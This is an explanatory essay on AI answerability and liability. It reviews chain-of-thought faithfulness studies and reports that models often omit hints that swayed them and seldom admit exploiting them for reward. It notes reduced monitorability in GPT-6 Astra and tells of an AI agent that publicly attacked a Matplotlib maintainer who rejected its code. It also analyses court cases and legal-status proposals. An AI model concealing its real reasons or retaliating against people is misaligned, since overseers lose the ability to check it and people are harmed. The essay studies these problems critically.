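Answerability is worth much less if the reasons a system states are not the ones that led to its decision. Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether this text mentions what influenced the answer. Their method has four steps:

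1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option, since there the hint apparently influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the researchers' main results. When a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When the researchers used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

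Young applied the method to 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and hints towards wrong answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time. This rate depended on the hint, and across models it ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

| What the hint claimed | Share of cases in which the model acknowledged it |
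|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data file lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The low figure for earlier conversations may partly result from the method. That hint appeared to change the answer only 650 times, in about 11 per cent of runs. The same kind of switch occurred in about 3 per cent of runs when the hinted option was moved to the top of the list with no added text. Some of the 650 switches may therefore have happened by chance, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the model to disclose.

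The exact percentages are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that he counted more kinds of response as acknowledgements. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent.

Model size did not explain much of the variation either. Among the newer models Young tested, the number of parameters in use was almost unrelated to the rate of acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had found that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks, but it tested faithfulness differently, by inserting mistakes into the reasoning or rewording it and seeing whether the answer changed.

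The most important result for the resident is the difference between the models' chains of thought and what they told the user. Young searched both for words such as "professor" and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, but a final answer is often only a line or two long and leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, if configuration D showed the resident only its final answer, she might not know what she needed to challenge.

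Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being unfaithful. No short text could mention everything that affected a calculation with billions of parameters. They took chains of thought that failed to mention a hint and replaced each with three dots. In many of their tests, more than 20 per cent of the answers then changed, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. Similarly, a human judge's dislike of a defendant may lead her to notice more weaknesses in his story, and those weaknesses may be her real reasons for convicting him.

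They also asked the models each question many times. With 16 attempts, the chance that Google's gemma-3-4b-it would mention a professor's hint at least once rose to almost 90 per cent, but it stayed below 50 per cent for the two other models. More attempts hardly helped with hints that came as data or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many explanations that seem unfaithful are just incomplete. This is a fair defence of the models' reasoning, but it doesn't help the resident much, because she gets one explanation and can't tell whether another would have mentioned something important.

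People are often wrong about their own reasons as well. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. They were still answerable for their choices, since someone could have shown them that the stockings were identical and asked them to think again. So a false explanation does not by itself rule out answerability. A system's answerability would be in more doubt if its explanations made no difference to what it did next.

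### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

The evidence about chains of thought may also become outdated quickly. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's document published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect what it is doing. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper the previous year calling such monitoring valuable but "fragile". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports concern that the problem could extend to later systems.

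Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor without a matching decline in its abilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". If agency means carrying out long tasks independently, Astra has a high degree of it. The loss of readable reasons would count against its agency only on a view like Pettit's, and even then it would matter more whether Astra could defend its decisions to the people they affected.

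### People watching a robot

Experiments can show whether people regard a readable machine as more of an agent. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, showed people a small tracked robot that moved around a pen looking for humans. Its program had six drives in order of priority, including "Sleep", "Detect Human" and "Emergency Avoid". Some people saw only the robot, while others also saw a screen on which each part of the program lit up when the robot used it. In one experiment, 45 people watched a video online, and in a second, 55 adults watched the robot itself at a science centre in Bristol.

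| | Video only | Video and plan | Robot only | Robot and plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy of their description (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Average rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display clearly improved people's understanding of the robot, though some still badly misunderstood it. One person with a science or engineering background wondered whether it was making a 3D map and might throw something into a bucket. In a separate study, *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers found a comparable improvement when a robot announced its plan aloud.

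Among people who watched the video, those shown the display were more likely to say the robot was thinking. Wortham and colleagues had expected the display to make people less likely to describe the robot in human terms. They suggest that the number of steps in the plan surprised people, who consider moving around a room easy. But the difference would not have been statistically significant if one person who saw the plan had said no instead of yes, and it was not significant in the Bristol experiment. The display made no significant difference to ratings of intelligence in either experiment.

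The labels may also have affected the answers. The screen described the robot's mechanism with phrases such as "Detect Human", which sound like goals. A screen that showed the robot's motor voltages would have been just as truthful and might have made people less inclined to say the robot was thinking. Researchers could test this by showing the same plan to one group with the labels and to another with plain numbers.

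Wortham and colleagues cite earlier research in which greater transparency was associated with giving a robot less credit and blame, and giving people more. As a robot becomes more transparent, someone could therefore become more willing to say that it is thinking while holding it less responsible.

These experiments measure how much agency people attribute to a machine. The robot ran the same program whether or not the screen was on, so the display can't have changed how much agency it had.

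### Readable but not governable

People who can read a system may still be unable to govern it. To govern configuration D, the city must be able to check its decisions, hear challenges to them, reverse the bad ones and stop D if necessary. Reading D's reasons helps people check and challenge its decisions, but it doesn't give anyone the power to reverse them. If D wrongly tells the resident that her house is in the conservation area, she may see the mistake at once, but she still can't build unless someone has the authority to reopen her case.

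Clear writing also doesn't show that anyone is in control. In *Pintarich*, the tax office's letter was easy to understand, but the officer who sent it had not read it. Similarly, all the members of an online community may be able to read its constitution, but the model determines how it applies to each of them.

Oversight can also fail because there is too much to read. If D issued 200 refusals a day and an official spent five minutes on each explanation, she would need nearly 17 hours to read them all. She would probably read a few and trust the rest, and fluent explanations might make her more willing to do so. Karnofsky wanted a tool's display to be readable so that its user could judge the result, but that protects people only if the user has the time to judge it and the power to reject it.

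A city can also control a system that it cannot read. It could allow D only to approve permits, or switch D off whenever too many appeals succeeded, without understanding any of D's reasoning. These controls might prevent a great deal of harm, but they would not enable the city to tell a resident why D had turned down her garage.

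## What the labels change about who answers for harm

A resident who loses money because configuration D wrongly refused permission for her garage will want someone to compensate her. The city may blame the program, and the program's supplier may blame the city. Both arguments often rely on calling the system an agent or a tool.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the underlying problem in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

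1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning in use cannot predict what it will do.
3. They are therefore not responsible for harm that results from what it has learned.

The machine isn't responsible either, so nobody is. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face this gap in responsibility.

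Suppose the city lets configuration D learn from appeals by adjusting its model whenever an official overturns a refusal. Applicants without lawyers seldom appeal, so D gradually learns to refuse them in borderline cases, although nobody wrote or wanted such a rule. One of these applicants is refused and loses $20,000 because her builder takes another job.

Even so, this may not be a responsibility gap. A careful engineer might have realised that appeals come mostly from people who can afford them. Negligence law usually requires that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact course of events. The owner of a bad-tempered dog, for example, can foresee that it may bite someone, even if she can't predict whom. There is a gap only if careful people could not have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred.

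Lawmakers can also impose strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does this for defective software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It would not help this applicant, because it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses. Lawmakers could close this gap in compensation by extending such a rule.

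A gap in blame is harder to close than a gap in compensation, because a payment does not identify a wrongdoer if nobody was careless. People accept that nobody is to blame when lightning strikes a house, but this is harder to accept for a refused permit, because the applicant used to be able to ask an official to defend the decision.

### Two ways to shift the blame

*Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay in Truthdig, describes a case in which someone blamed an agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then researched him and published a post attacking him. The person responsible for the agent later told Shambaugh anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight. This is a poor excuse, since that person chose to supervise the agent so little.

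Calling a system a tool can shift the blame to its user. A company that sells hammers can fairly say that customers are responsible for what they hit. The same reply is less fair from the maker of a program that customers can't inspect, or of one with no documented way to stop it, like some products in the AI Agent Index.

Calling an AI system a tool or an agent may be accurate without excusing anyone for the harm it causes. An employer can be liable for the mistakes of her staff, who are agents, and a manufacturer can be liable for faulty brakes, which are not agents.

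### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts that the site's chatbot said passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused the reduction.

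The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. None of these requirements concerns what kind of thing a chatbot is. The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada gave it no information about that.

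Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this argument "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called the argument remarkable. He said the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

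Calling the chatbot an "agent" would not have helped Air Canada, even if the label had fitted. A business is generally liable for what its representatives tell customers in the course of their work, so the airline would have been in much the same position if a human employee had given the same advice. Rehak starts from the opposite view of chatbots but reaches a similar result. He argues that a chatbot cannot lie, because lying requires knowledge of the truth, and that complaints about false statements should therefore go to the organisation that runs it.

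The *Moffatt* decision carries little legal weight. In an email exchange among law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Daly (2024) points out that an employee represented the airline and that parties before this tribunal generally may not use lawyers. In the same exchange, Steve Hedley called the tribunal's analysis rather superficial, but Kelvin Low thought the result must be correct, because a company can make statements with any technology it likes but should expect to be liable if they are wrong.

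### A software company as an employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used screening software from Workday. Every company turned him down. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (U.S. District Court, N.D. California, 2024) mentions one application he sent at 12:55 a.m., which the company rejected within an hour. Mobley claims that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

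Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that federal discrimination statutes did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it. In July she let the main part of the new version proceed. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, and employers cannot avoid them by handing hiring to someone else. According to the law firm Proskauer, she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage".

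The agent in this ruling is Workday, not its software. A company is a legal person and can represent another company, so Judge Lin did not have to decide whether a program can be an agent. She did consider what the program allegedly did, and distinguished software that merely applies an employer's own criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. On that reasoning, the maker of an ordinary spreadsheet would presumably not be an agent, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants.

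The judge asked both sides whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college, the law firm Epstein Becker Green reports. An employer that did not know about this would not have intended to discriminate. The vendor would have, but it might escape liability if it could say it had only supplied a tool. Calling the vendor an agent helps to close this gap in responsibility.

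At that stage, Judge Lin had to assume that the alleged facts were true, so her ruling did not establish that the software discriminates. She also rejected the claim that Workday itself meant to discriminate. The remaining claim was that its screening put some groups at a disadvantage, and that claim does not require proof of intent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, again without deciding whether Mobley was right.

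### Instruments and the autonomy defence

Under section 1.04 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a program cannot legally be an agent or a principal because it is not a legal person. According to the accompanying comment, when a program malfunctions in ways that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty instrument.

This conflicts with Matthias's first premise, at least as a matter of law, because unexpected behaviour does not by itself release the user from liability. But the comment doesn't show that the user is always liable. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may not be liable for the crash, and someone whose software fails without warning may have a similar defence. The comment also covers only the person who uses the program, while other parts of the law cover its maker.

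California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers makers as well. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So neither the city nor its supplier could escape liability in California by saying that configuration D had acted on its own.

AB 316 prevents companies from using an AI's autonomy as an excuse, but it does not determine who pays. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and the fault of others. The city could argue that no careful city would have expected D to learn to refuse people without lawyers, and the supplier could blame the city for letting D learn from appeals. If both had taken every reasonable care, the applicant might still receive nothing, so the statute leaves open the rare case that Matthias described.

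### A shopping assistant

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its store. Perplexity did not make the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. A district judge temporarily barred the Assistant from the store in March 2026. In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

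Amazon and Perplexity disputed who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity is responsible because its servers direct the Assistant. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in someone's address, and said the software had no intent apart from what its user told it to do.

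The three judges sided with Perplexity. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". Access means entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. They added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute narrowly, and that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

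The Assistant does not act in its user's place as a human representative would. If the user asked a friend to log in and buy a kettle, the friend could access the computer herself because she is a person. When the user asks the Assistant to do it, only the user accesses the computer.

Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle whose tool it is, because two people can operate one machine, as when a crane driver moves a load while a colleague on the ground directs her. The judges accepted that Perplexity might access Amazon's computers if it controlled the Assistant in some other way. A software industry association that supported Amazon complained that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the association warned of "profound uncertainty" about when the operator of such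 a tool is responsible for what the tool does.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, the same model could receive the same request and buy the same kettle, but Perplexity's computers would contact Amazon's, and Perplexity might be the one accessing them. The result could therefore change even though the Assistant would be no more or less of an agent.

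The decision does not settle who will pay if the Assistant orders ten kettles instead of one. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other types of case. They also noted that Amazon could still restrict access through its terms of service, which bind its customers. Customers who use the Assistant might then be the ones in breach, as people who distrust the word "tool" would expect.

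On 10 September, the appeals court refused to rehear the case, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026), a public-relations trade article updated in late November, says that the case is back in the district court and that Amazon has amended its complaint. Amazon could still win, because the August decision concerned only the temporary ban.

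### Which sense of "agent" mattered

These cases and rules do not use "agent" for the same thing.

| Case or rule | How it uses the labels | What liability depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | The airline lists it among its representatives | Whether the airline took care over what its website said |
| Workday's software | The company, not the program, may be a representative | Whether employers delegated part of their hiring to the company |
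| *Restatement*, section 1.04 | A program cannot be a representative | The ordinary rules for faulty instruments |
| AB 316 | It rules out a defence based on AI acting by itself | The ordinary rules on causation, foreseeability and fault |
| Perplexity's Assistant | "Agent" is the name for a product that acts, and the judges class it as a tool | Who entered Amazon's computers |

Liability did not depend on whether the system had goals or mental states of its own in any of the three court cases. Perplexity came closest to raising the question when it denied that its software had any independent intent, but the judges relied on the word "whoever" instead. That word covers companies, so the Assistant was excluded because it lacked legal status, which having a mind would not have given it. The relevant facts were the software's job and which computers it contacted. In *Pintarich*, too, the mental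 process that mattered was an official's, not the computer's.

A system's inner workings may matter more when liability depends on what someone knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. One side argued that the trades should not stand because the other had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer had known, because the programs did only what he had written. That approach would be harder to apply to a language model that negotiates a price its developers never considered. A court might have to look at what the company knew about the model's general behaviour, or decide whether anything in the model counts as knowledge.

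### Legal status for AI systems

Some people would close the gap by giving AI systems their own limited legal status. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Supporters of such proposals often point out that companies already have legal personhood. An AI system with its own fund could pay its victims, who would not have to find out which of several firms was at fault.

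In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting some future AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that a system with aims of its own would then benefit from cooperating with people and have something to lose by attacking them. Unlike the argument about compensation, this one applies only to systems that have aims and respond to incentives. It gives little reason to grant status to configuration D if D would behave the same whether or not it owned anything.

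A Truthdig essay argues against giving AI legal status and says some American states are already drafting laws to prohibit it. The writer, a specialist in neurological intensive care, warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by saying the bot did it. An AI agent can write an apology but cannot bear punishment or repair the damage.

Suppose a company gives its AI agent legal status and a fund of $10,000, and the agent causes $200,000 of damage. If the company owes nothing beyond that fund, the victims lose $190,000. Lawmakers could require the agent to carry insurance, but they could also require the company to carry it, and then the agent would not need legal status. If the company remained liable alongside the agent, the agent's status would not shield the company, but it would also add little for the victims.

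The essay proposes "authorized agency" instead. Each AI agent would have a defined scope of permitted actions and a publicly named person who authorized that scope. This person would answer for the agent, even when it went beyond its permissions, and could always switch it off. Tracing an action back to that person would require good logs.

A named person would have prevented the anonymous excuse in the Matplotlib case. But in a large organisation, that person might take the blame for decisions others made. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the permit office named a junior official as answerable for D's 200 refusals a day, she could not check them all, and the supplier might welcome having her to blame. The proposal requires her to have real authority, so she would need the power to reduce D's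 workload or stop D. A court should also still be able to hold the supplier liable.

Legal status would be more useful where nobody is left to sue. A program might keep trading with money in its account after the company that launched it had closed. A rule that let victims claim the money directly would help them without requiring anyone to regard the program as an agent. Maritime law has long allowed people to claim against a ship itself and have a court sell it to pay them, even if its owner is abroad and never appears in court.
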